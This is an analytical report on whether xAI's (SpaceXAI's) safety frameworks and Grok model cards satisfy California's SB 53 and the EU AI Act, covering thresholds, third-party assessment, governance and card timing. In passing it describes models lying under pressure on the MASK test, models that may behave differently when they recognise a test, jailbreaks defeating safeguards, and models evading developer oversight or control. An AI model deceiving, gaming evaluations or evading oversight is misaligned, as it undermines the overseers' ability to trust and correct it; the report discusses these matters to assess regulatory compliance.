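# Whether xAI's Documentation Meets EU and California Transparency Obligations

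## What is xAI, what does it publish and which rules cover it?

xAI is the American company that develops Grok, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. It belongs to SpaceX, the spaceflight company that Elon Musk controls. Two laws oblige it to disclose information about its most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 after its bill number, requires large developers to publish safety documents and to report dangerous incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task, to document those models and adopt a copyright policy. It adds safety duties for the most powerful ones.

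The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the worst risks, and the public can then judge the explanation.

### The company and its legal entities

Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with 11 AI researchers and announced it that July, according to Quartz. The company began as a Nevada public-benefit corporation, which commits a business to a social purpose alongside profit, but had dropped that status by May 2024. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, effective 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI's parent, X.AI Holdings Corp.,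 effective 2 February 2026.

xAI announced in July 2026 that it was now called SpaceXAI, as Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reported. In October, Musk said he would rename it again, to SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) linked the change to President Trump's push for the term "super intelligence". The company's website now uses the name SpaceXSI, but the European Commission still lists the company as xAI.

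A regulator has to address a legal person, and it is not entirely clear which one that would be. SpaceXAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 October, are a contract between the user and SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. Goldman's *Catching Up on X's TOS Formation Cases* (2026) describes a case in a California federal court in which consumers are suing the same entity over the way Grok subscriptions renew. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade-secrets suit names two Nevada entities as plaintiffs, X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC. SpaceXAI LLC appears to be X.AI LLC under a new name, but this is an inference.

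SB 53 applies to the person who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The AI Act applies to the provider, roughly whoever develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. SpaceXAI LLC is the entity most likely to have duties under both laws, but the consumer terms do not establish which entity trains Grok, since the company that offers it to consumers may not be the one that trains it. This uncertainty mainly affects which entity an enforcement action would name. It does not exempt xAI from SB 53, because the law adds together the revenue of companies under common control.

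SpaceX has told investors that these laws apply to its AI business. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), the company warned that the AI Act, California's act and a similar New York law are sources of regulatory risk for xAI.

### Frameworks, model cards and transparency reports

A safety framework is a company's standing policy for dangerous capabilities across all its frontier models. It should state which capabilities would worry the company, how the company tests for them and what it does when a model has them. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must address, including the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. The developer must also review the framework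 every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. xAI's current safety framework is its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, dated 30 December 2025.

A model card describes a single model, usually covering its purpose, test results and safeguards. Developers published model cards for years before any law required them. Because the format was voluntary, cards vary widely in length and candour.

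The transparency report is SB 53's own creation. A developer must publish one at or before the release of each new frontier model, and again for any substantially modified version. The basic contents are undemanding:

- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date, languages and types of output
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. According to AGORA's text of the law, the developer doesn't need a separate transparency report if its model card includes all the required information.

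All of these safety disclosures depend on the term "catastrophic risk", which is defined narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Abusive or sexual output from a chatbot, however harmful, does not by itself meet this definition, so a complete set of SB 53 documents might not mention it.

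### Grok and California's thresholds

SB 53 applies in full only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that meets only the computing threshold must still publish the basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a framework.

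xAI does not need to have disclosed its training compute for outsiders to form a view. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its dataset to exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26. When California enacted the law in September 2025, its thresholds caught only three models, by the count of Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, who name OpenAI and xAI as examples of the developers concerned.

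Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. It started from what it knew of Grok 3 and assumed a degree of scaling up, and it warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are often vague. Even so, Grok 4 probably exceeds California's threshold. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 246 million hours at full speed would come to about 9 × 10^26 operations. With that many hours, Grok 4 would fall below the threshold only if the chips had run at less than about 11% of full speed, which would be remarkably poor. The estimate of hours could also be wrong, but it would take a large error to change the conclusion.

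It is less clear which later models need a transparency report. A company that has trained one frontier model remains a frontier developer, but it must publish a report only for models that are themselves above the threshold. A small model that xAI trained from scratch might not need one. A model that xAI made by training Grok 4 further would need one if the changes were substantial, because AGORA's text counts the original run together with any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Outsiders can rarely tell which case applies to a given model. The legislature seems to have seen the problem, because it told the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and to consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

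The revenue test is much easier. *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (Axios, 2026) reports that SpaceX had $18.67 billion in consolidated revenue in 2025. SpaceX did not yet own xAI that year, but SB 53 defines an affiliate by direct or indirect control, and SpaceX describes both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control". This is accounting language, not an admission about SB 53, but it reflects Musk's control of all the companies, which is the relevant fact under the statute.

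xAI meets the revenue test even without counting revenue from rockets and satellites. Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026) reports that the former xAI division, which includes X, had revenue of $737 million in the second quarter of 2025, which alone exceeds the annual threshold. The division took in $2.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, so xAI will meet the test in 2027 as well.

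### Grok and the EU's threshold

The AI Act applies regardless of a provider's revenue. Article 53 imposes documentation and copyright duties on all providers of general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

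Some models, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fall between the EU and California compute thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with 3.4 × 10^25 floating-point operations. Grok 4 is far above both thresholds. Epoch estimates that its training used fifty times the EU threshold, and that Grok 3's used more than ten times. No plausible error in these estimates would put either model below the thresholds.

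The EU duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, so where a model is available can matter more than its compute. Axios' *Scoop* reported that xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 without making it available in the EU. Such a delay postpones the EU duties for that model but does not affect the Californian ones. It also does not take xAI as a whole outside the Act. The company's terms of service include special provisions for users in the European Economic Area.

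### What xAI signed in July 2025

The EU has a voluntary rulebook for these duties, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code"), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and its safety and security chapter to Article 55. On 31 July xAI said that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quotes a post on X in which xAI said that it supports AI safety but finds other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach". The complaint also covered the AI Act, which, unlike the Code, is mandatory.

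In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and mentions xAI separately. The Commission says that because xAI signed only one chapter, it will have to show that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations "via alternative adequate means".

Signing the Code changes how a provider proves compliance but doesn't change its underlying duties. A signatory can cite its adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance, and the European Commission then focuses on monitoring that adherence. A provider that opts out of a chapter loses this benefit for the subject the chapter covers. It must tell the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, what measures it has taken instead and why they suffice. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's, and warns that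 non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

On safety, the natural standard for judging xAI is the safety chapter it signed. On transparency and copyright, xAI has chosen to make its own case to the AI Office, and outsiders can't tell from the Commission's public statement whether it has done so, or how well. xAI's signature is weaker evidence than it might seem that the company accepts the "systemic risk" label, because the Commission also lets providers of less powerful models sign the safety chapter. The compute estimates are better evidence that Article 55 applies.

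### When the duties began, and how to test compliance

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. A Grok model that xAI released in the autumn of 2025 therefore needed no transparency report under SB 53, but the EU obligations already applied, although the Commission could not yet enforce them.

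For each document these laws require, we can ask whether xAI published it (and on time), whether it contains what the law requires, and whether it is true and xAI follows it. A company can pass the first two tests and fail the third. SB 53 requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework as well as publish it, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework. This ban exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an error alone does not establish a violation.

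The contents test is often the easiest to pass because SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe their approach to a topic, and a description with little detail may be enough. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive information if they explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

Some duties run only to regulators, and there outsiders cannot apply even the first test.

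| What xAI owes | Who receives it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (SB 53) | The public | The document, minus redactions |
| Transparency report or equivalent model card (SB 53) | The public | The document, minus redactions |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments for internal use of models (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that xAI sets and communicates to the Office in writing | Nothing, unless xAI releases it |
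| Critical safety incident reports (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised, aggregated information in yearly reports from 2027 |
| Model Report, an account of a model's risks and safeguards (the Code) | The AI Office | What xAI or the AI Office chooses to release |
| Explanation of how xAI meets the transparency and copyright duties (AI Act) | The AI Office | What xAI or the AI Office chooses to release |

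California exempts both kinds of confidential filing from its public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. If no incident report from xAI is visible, that could equally mean that there was no incident, that the state is holding a report in confidence, or that xAI failed to report one. Earlier versions of SB 53 provided for public disclosure of the internal-use assessments and for independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed both provisions to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

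## Does xAI's risk framework contain what SB 53 requires?

xAI's framework of 30 December 2025 probably satisfied a lenient reading of SB 53, with one gap, but the version that replaced it, effective 30 June 2026, probably doesn't. The December version addresses all ten topics that SB 53 lists, though it gives some of them a single sentence and leaves out half of one. The June version is better on security and cyberattacks, but it contains no numerical limits, does not mention outside assessment of catastrophic risk and has almost nothing on xAI's internal use of its own models.

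### The ten required topics

The table compares xAI's December 2025 and June 2026 frameworks with the topics listed in subdivision (a) of the law's central section, which appears in full in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. "Present" means the text is specific enough for a regulator to check whether xAI does what it describes. "Thin" means the text addresses the topic but contains little that a regulator could check. The statute doesn't use these labels, and a thin entry may well be lawful.

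| Required topic | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National, international and industry standards | Thin. Names an AI risk framework from NIST (the US standards agency), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 and practices of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Thin. Keeps the NIST and ISO/IEC references and drops the Forum |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Thin. Two numerical limits, neither of them on capabilities | Thin. Mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but states none |
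| 3. Mitigations based on assessments | Present for biology and chemistry: refusal training, standing instructions and filters on listed topics. Thin for cyberattacks | Present. Similar tools, plus filters and monitoring against cyberattacks, but no list of restricted biology and chemistry topics |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Present for release: xAI reviews test results and safeguards. Thin for internal use | Present for release: xAI proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable. Thin for internal use |
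| 5. Third-party assessment | Thin. Names groups that helped design the safeguards and cites unnamed assessors on cyberattacks | Absent |
| 6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a model is "substantially modified" | Thin on updating, absent on modification | Thin on updating, absent on modification |
| 7. Security of model weights | Present. Encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring | Present. Adds a written security goal and a NIST security standard |
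| 8. Critical safety incidents | Thin. Lists ways to detect incidents and steps that xAI "may" take | Present. xAI will investigate, and will send reports to authorities when the law requires |
| 9. Internal governance | Thin. Unnamed "risk owners" and anonymous reporting by employees | Thin. Unnamed "risk owners" and compliance reviews |
| 10. Risks from internal use | Thin. One sentence | Absent, apart from a passing reference |

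The gap in the sixth row matters because a substantial modification triggers a new transparency report, and the framework is supposed to explain how the developer decides whether it has made one. xAI releases models in quick succession, and its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as an extension of Grok 4.5 with longer supplemental training. xAI did publish a card for the model, but a reader could not determine from either framework whether it had to.

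xAI uses more third-party assessment than the June text describes. It gave outside evaluators a version of Grok 4.6 without its usual restrictions, and reports that they corroborated its own findings on the model's hacking ability. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) discusses tests of Grok 4.6 by an outside evaluator, LatchBio, and promises more third-party evaluations. But SB 53 requires the framework itself to describe third-party assessment, so these evaluations do not meet the requirement.

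The missing material on internal use is harder to excuse, because xAI already gives its models significant work inside the company. According to the Grok 4.6 card, xAI used an earlier checkpoint of the model to speed up the software that serves its own chat responses. In five hours, the model worked through 297 possible optimizations and proposed seven code changes, three of which are now in production. SB 53's tenth topic covers this kind of use, including the risk that a model circumvents its developer's oversight. The closest provision in the June framework says that xAI may re-evaluate a model if its "integrations into xAI's systems" materially increase risk.

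### What the two numerical limits measured

The December framework set two conditions for deploying a system. One, on biology and chemistry, was that the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a private set that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The set also included harmless questions.

This measures how often the safeguards fail. The link to catastrophic risk is fairly direct, since SB 53's definition includes expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. But 5% is not obviously a low failure rate. If each restricted question had an independent 5% chance of being answered, a user would have a better-than-even chance of at least one answer after 14 questions, and about a 90% chance after 45. Real refusals aren't independent, because a model tends to treat similar questions alike, so these figures are only a rough guide to what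 a persistent user could obtain.

*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticizes the August 2025 version, which had the same limit, on two further grounds. xAI did not specify whether the limit applies when users try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A low failure rate on a fixed set of questions also offers little protection if a user can find one jailbreak that works every time.

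The choice of questions matters at least as much as the numerical limit. Grok 4.6 refused every query in xAI's own sets of dangerous biology and chemistry questions. It refused 59% of LatchBio's tasks, which look like ordinary research and hide the hazard in attached data or mislabelled files. xAI reports that this was the best result of any model tested. Grok 4.6 would easily stay within a 1-in-20 limit on xAI's questions but far exceed it on LatchBio's.

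xAI's other limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test whose name stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The tester asks the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a setting that pushes it towards a false answer. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a prospective visitor asks about living woolly mammoths. If the model's answer under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, it has lied.

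The link to catastrophic risk is much weaker here. SB 53's definition covers a model that evades its developer's control, and a deceptive model would be harder to control, but the critique argues that MASK mostly measures whether a model will lie when its instructions favour a particular conclusion. That reveals little about whether the model has goals of its own. A model with such goals might notice the test and behave well. xAI concedes part of this in its framework, which warns that a system may act differently if it recognizes a testing environment.

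Even if MASK were a good test, 1 in 2 would be a very loose limit. Evasions and refusals don't count as lies, so a model could pass while giving few honest answers. According to the critique, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in only 14%.

There is also a legal problem with both limits. SB 53 asks for thresholds that identify whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The 1-in-20 limit tests safeguards, and the MASK limit tests a behavioural tendency. The December framework does name four tests of capability:

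- the Virology Capabilities Test, on practical laboratory skills
- the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge
- BioLP-bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory protocol
- Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges

But xAI attached no score to any of them, so no result would have required it to act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI with having quantitative thresholds but criticized the framework for not specifying how a breach would lead to mitigation.

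xAI has a partial answer to this. A company that assumes its models already have dangerous biological knowledge, and puts safeguards on all of them, does not need a capability threshold for biology. This doesn't help with the other risks. On nuclear and radiological weapons, xAI reasoned in December that its models pose an acceptable risk because governments control the materials and the models have probably not trained on secret information. That could be right today, but the same reasoning would clear almost any future model, however capable.

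The June framework drops both limits and puts no numbers in their place. In it, xAI says it weighs all the evidence when judging whether "a threshold has been reached". The Grok 4.6 card cites the June framework as defining the capability thresholds, and reports that the model scores below them on dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). The card gives scores of 67.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 90.0% on the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, but readers have no published figure to compare them with.

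xAI may keep its thresholds in an internal document, or in a fuller framework for EU regulators. But a developer that redacts its framework has to explain the redactions, and xAI does not mention any in the June text.

### How firmly xAI commits itself

The December framework uses the word "may" 31 times, about half of them in reference to xAI's own conduct. For example, xAI may publish benchmark results, notify law enforcement of an imminent threat, shut down a dangerous system and hold a post-mortem afterwards. The rest are ordinary uses, such as the statement that language models may lie under pressure.

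The framework's wording matters because the duty to comply with it depends on that wording. A company can hardly breach a sentence about what it "may" do. A developer that publishes a firm limit is legally bound by it, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. The June version still uses "may" about two dozen times, although some of its commitments are firmer. For example, xAI now says it will carry out a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.

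The December text was weakest on cyberattacks. xAI wrote that it "currently relies on our basic refusal policy", under which it trains and instructs its public models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. Its justification was that outside assessors had found its models less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks requiring many linked exploits. (The same document also mentions filters for cyberterrorism, so the drafting may understate what xAI did.)

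A refusal policy of this kind does little against a user who hides their intent, for instance by claiming to test their own network. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the policy doesn't prevent those if there is no malicious request to refuse.

xAI had changed its position by June. The new framework describes frontier models as already able to give "meaningful uplift" in planning and carrying out cyberattacks, and it adds filters, monitoring of live use and tests of resistance to jailbreaks. This is a substantial improvement, and it suggests that the December approach became outdated within six months.

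The governance provisions are weak in both versions. xAI assigns each risk to a "risk owner" but does not specify who these people are, whom they report to or whether they can stop a release. SB 53 doesn't require names, and few companies would publish them. More seriously, the December text made risk owners responsible both for mitigating risks and for periodically auditing whether xAI was following the framework. Nothing in the text prevents a risk owner from auditing their own work. The June text refers to legal and compliance reviews, which could be more independent, but omits December's promise that employees could report non-adherence anonymously and without retaliation.

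The December framework has one sentence on risks from internal use: "For internal use, we review catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout." This is a reasonable statement of intent, but it does not explain who carries out the review, what tests they use, how much use counts as extensive, or what happens if they find a problem.

### What xAI changed, and whether it had to explain

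xAI has published at least four versions. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 applied only to future models, and the company planned to update it within three months. The update took six. The draft had included example thresholds for scores on capability tests, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and Grok 4's results on hacking tests were well above them by the time the replacement appeared. xAI's August 2025 framework left those thresholds out and introduced the two limits on restricted queries and dishonesty.

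The December version was mostly the August text with additions for SB 53. In August, xAI had focused on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and in December it adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, with its lower figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also added:

- a statement that the framework complies with SB 53
- the paragraph on standards
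- specific practices for protecting model weights
- the audits by risk owners
- the sentence on internal use

The two numerical limits stayed the same. The editing was not very careful, and a footnote and a page number from the August document ended up in the middle of a sentence about BioLP-bench.

The June 2026 version is much closer to a new document. xAI organizes it around the EU's term "systemic risk", and neither SB 53 nor the phrase "catastrophic risk" appears in it. It adds harmful manipulation as a risk area, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) shows that xAI was already testing for this in April. It drops a passage from December that allowed xAI to release a model when the expected benefits outweighed the risks a benchmark had identified. It also drops the claim that xAI's security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. The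 new security goal must name the attackers xAI is defending against, including insiders and state-sponsored groups, but xAI does not claim its defences would stop them.

SB 53 requires xAI to review its framework every year but to update it only "as appropriate", so a review need not lead to any changes. The law is stricter about material changes, which xAI must justify within 30 days. The December revision needed no justification because it came before the law took effect. The June revision needed one because it removed every numerical limit and the only description of outside assessment, which is a material change on any sensible reading. Counting from the revision's effective date, xAI had until 30 July 2026 to justify it.

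The June text does not contain a justification for the changes. It includes only a general remark that xAI may change its approach as it gains experience, which doesn't explain any particular change. SB 53 does not require the justification to be in the framework, so xAI could have posted it elsewhere, most naturally alongside the safety documents on its *Trust & Safety* page. It is unclear whether it did. If it didn't, this would be one of the easier violations to prove, since the regulator would not need to judge the quality of xAI's disclosures.

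### Whether a general description is enough

xAI's main defence would be the law's light touch: SB 53 asks for a description and sets no minimum standard. The legislative history supports this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis of an earlier draft, described transparency as the bill's means of ensuring safety and accountability. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. On this view, a weak framework serves the law's purpose by being visibly weak. Anyone could read in the December text that xAI would accept a model that lied 49% of the time on MASK, and could draw their own conclusions.

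The opposing view starts from the statute's definition of a framework, which AGORA's text gives as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A protocol is normally a procedure someone could follow, which is more than a statement of aims. The legislature also found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and called for "standardized, and objective reporting". It would be strange if a company could satisfy the law with the same vagueness that prompted it. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) similarly argues that the law requires specificity that developers' existing protocols may lack.

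Nobody can be very sure of the minimum that SB 53 requires. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, drew partly on the law to write a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), but warned that even this template might not fully comply.

The defence seems strong for the entries marked "thin" in the table, because the statute gives a regulator little basis for arguing that two sentences on standards are too few. The defence is much weaker for topics that xAI leaves out, because the law requires a description of "all of the following". A developer that never used outside assessors could perhaps comply by saying so, but omitting the topic does not describe any approach. The June version is therefore at greater legal risk than the December one, even though some of its safeguards are better.

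Anthropic's equivalent document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shows that a fuller description is possible. By Anthropic's account, it covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and sets out tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities against these risks. It also describes Anthropic's approach to mitigations, protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. The clearest difference is that xAI's June text refers to "risk tiers" without describing any of them.

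Anthropic sets a high standard for comparison. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave it the highest overall grade of the companies assessed, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. Those grades cover safety practice in general, and SB 53 doesn't require one developer to match another. But xAI's framework compares poorly even with Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for legal compliance. Anthropic describes what it considers best practice in a separate voluntary policy. OpenAI similarly addresses legal requirements in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its safety work.

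The June version's omissions would be easy to fix. xAI could restore the December passages on outside assessors and internal use, publish the thresholds that the Grok 4.6 card refers to, and add a paragraph on when it considers a model substantially modified.

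## Did xAI's model cards appear on time and with the required contents?

xAI has released at least four Grok models since SB 53 took effect, and only Grok 4.6 clearly had a model card on its release day. The card for Grok 4.5 came five or six days late. Grok 4.20 was already public when xAI wrote its card, and it is unclear whether xAI ever published one for Grok 4.3. The Grok 4.20 card covers almost everything the law lists, the Grok 4.5 card leaves out several items, and the Grok 4.6 card restores only some of them. These shortfalls are violations only if the models count as frontier models under SB 53, which is harder to show for the newer ones than it might seem.

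### The transparency-report duty

The law, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report on its website "before, or concurrently with," deploying any new or substantially modified frontier model. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, summarizes the deadline as "by the time they deploy". The same section gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a change to their safety framework, so the legislature could have allowed extra time for transparency reports but chose not to.

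xAI's report must contain eleven items. Seven are basic facts about the developer and the model, which every frontier developer must provide. The other four are summaries of work on catastrophic risk, which only large developers such as xAI must provide. A model card that contains all eleven can serve as the report. The law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice but does not require it, so a card can comply even if it is shorter than a rival's. Because the law requires only summaries of the risk work, a developer could probably comply in two or three pages.

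### When each card appeared

| Model | First release | Date on xAI's card | Timing under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Some time after release | No duty yet |
| Grok 4.1 | 2025 | Unclear | No duty yet |
| Grok 4.20 | Probably by 9 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Probably late |
| Grok 4.3 | 17 April 2026 (paid beta), 30 April (general API) | Unclear whether a card exists | Late or missing, unless xAI posted a card with the beta |
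| Grok 4.5 | 8 or 9 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, revised 20 July | Five or six days late |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, revised 17 August | On time |

xAI had a habit of late cards before any law required them. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company had released Grok 4 without a safety report. It did produce a card later, because it reuses a test from "the Grok 4 model card" in its card for Grok 4.20.

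The best evidence that the Grok 4.20 card was late comes from xAI, which wrote in the card of 7 April that the model was publicly available at the time of writing through its consumer web and mobile apps. A generous reading is that the model launched that day. But Vercel's *Grok 4.3*, a catalogue page from a company that resells access to AI models, also lists an xAI model released on 9 March 2026 with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 2 million tokens, or word fragments. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists the same context window, so this is probably the same model. If so, developers could use Grok 4.20 for 29 days before the card appeared. Google Cloud's general release came on 14 April, a week after the card, but the duty applies at first deployment, so the later release does not make the card timely.

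Grok 4.3 is the least clear case. Doolpa's *xAI Ships Grok 4.3 Beta Quietly* (2026) reported that xAI added the model to its website on 17 April for subscribers paying $300 a month, with no press release, blog post or model card. Codersera's *Grok 4.3* (2026) gives 30 April as the date of general release through xAI's API, the interface other software uses to call a model. Both are small technology sites, and these dates are less certain than the others.

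There is some evidence that a Grok 4.3 card exists. Microsoft offers the model through its cloud service and refers customers to "the xAI Grok 4.3 model card" for details of risk evaluations and mitigations. But Microsoft's description of Grok 4.3 repeats the opening sentence of the Grok 4.20 card almost word for word. xAI may have reused that opening in a Grok 4.3 card, or Microsoft may have adapted the Grok 4.20 card and changed the name. A Grok 4.3 card would not satisfy SB 53 if xAI had shared it only with business partners, because the developer has to publish the report on its own website. AWS's *Grok 4.3*, a reseller's product description that Amazon labels as a model card, doesn't meet this requirement either.

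The dates for Grok 4.5 are much firmer. Axios reported the launch on 8 July. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026), published the same day, quoted Musk's promise of public access on 9 July. Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026) also dated the public launch to 9 July and noted that it came without a model card. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July on its cover and lists the channels through which the model "is available". xAI was therefore five or six days late, depending on which launch date is used.

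The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* of 20 July did not fix the omissions discussed below. It grew from 22 pages to 28, mostly by adding benchmarks in areas such as chip design and 3D modelling. xAI also changed its account of whether safeguards were active during some of the biology tests. xAI did not list the changes, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to find them.

xAI's documents suggest that it published the Grok 4.6 model card at or near launch, although some early coverage described the release as another without a card. Hall (2026), in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, reported the release shortly before 16:00 UTC on 12 August, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) followed that evening. xAI dated the card 12 August, and it was online by the 13th. The cover date does not show the hour of publication, so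 reporters may well have looked before the card was up. But the gap was at most slightly more than a day, and a regulator would probably accept same-day publication as concurrent.

On 17 August, xAI revised the card to correct the results of four tests, including its main hacking test and its test of honesty under pressure. The card had shown wrong figures for its first five days. SB 53 requires the results to be published at the time of deployment, and it's debatable whether publishing wrong results on time meets that requirement. xAI did disclose the corrections in a changelog, which it had not done for Grok 4.5.

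Grok 4.6 appears to be the latest numbered model. *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026) reports that Musk told investors in August that xAI planned to release Grok 5 before the end of 2026, and that he has discussed a target of about 6 trillion parameters. A model that large would test the duty much more clearly than the releases so far, because xAI could hardly describe it as a minor update.

### Betas, APIs and partial releases

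xAI might respond that some of these dates are too early because the model had not yet fully launched. The statute leaves little room for this. In the text that AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) reproduces, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not mention the general public. An API exists so that customers can combine a model with their own software, so API access is close to the central case.

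This rules out the most obvious defence for Grok 4.5, that the model was not yet in xAI's consumer apps or on X when xAI published the card on 14 July. xAI planned to add it there "at a later date", but according to Quartz (2026), customers could already use Grok 4.5 at launch through xAI's developer console, its coding agent Grok Build and every plan of Cursor, a coding tool. SpaceX had acquired Cursor by then, so xAI could perhaps argue that Cursor was no longer a third party, but Cursor's customers were still third parties.

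xAI's own framework may encourage the wrong reading. In the version of June 2026, xAI describes its evaluations as preceding the "wider deployment" of its models. SB 53 has no concept of wider deployment, and a developer that waits for the consumer launch before publishing its card will usually miss the deadline.

Betas are harder to classify, because the law excludes access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. The early snapshot of Grok 4.20 that xAI gave to outside evaluators clearly falls within this exception. The Grok 4.3 beta probably doesn't, because subscribers paid $300 a month for a service that included the model and presumably wanted to use it. xAI would also have learned from their use, but every developer learns from its customers, so an exception for any release that produces useful feedback would cover almost every release.

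Grok 4.5 also had a beta, and PYMNTS reported that SpaceX was expanding access after positive feedback from testers. If the testers were outside customers doing their own work, deployment began before 8 July and the card was later than the table shows. If they were xAI employees, or outsiders xAI had recruited mainly to find faults, the July launch is the right starting point. Since either is possible, the launch date is the fairer one to use in judging xAI.

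### New models, modified models and the compute threshold

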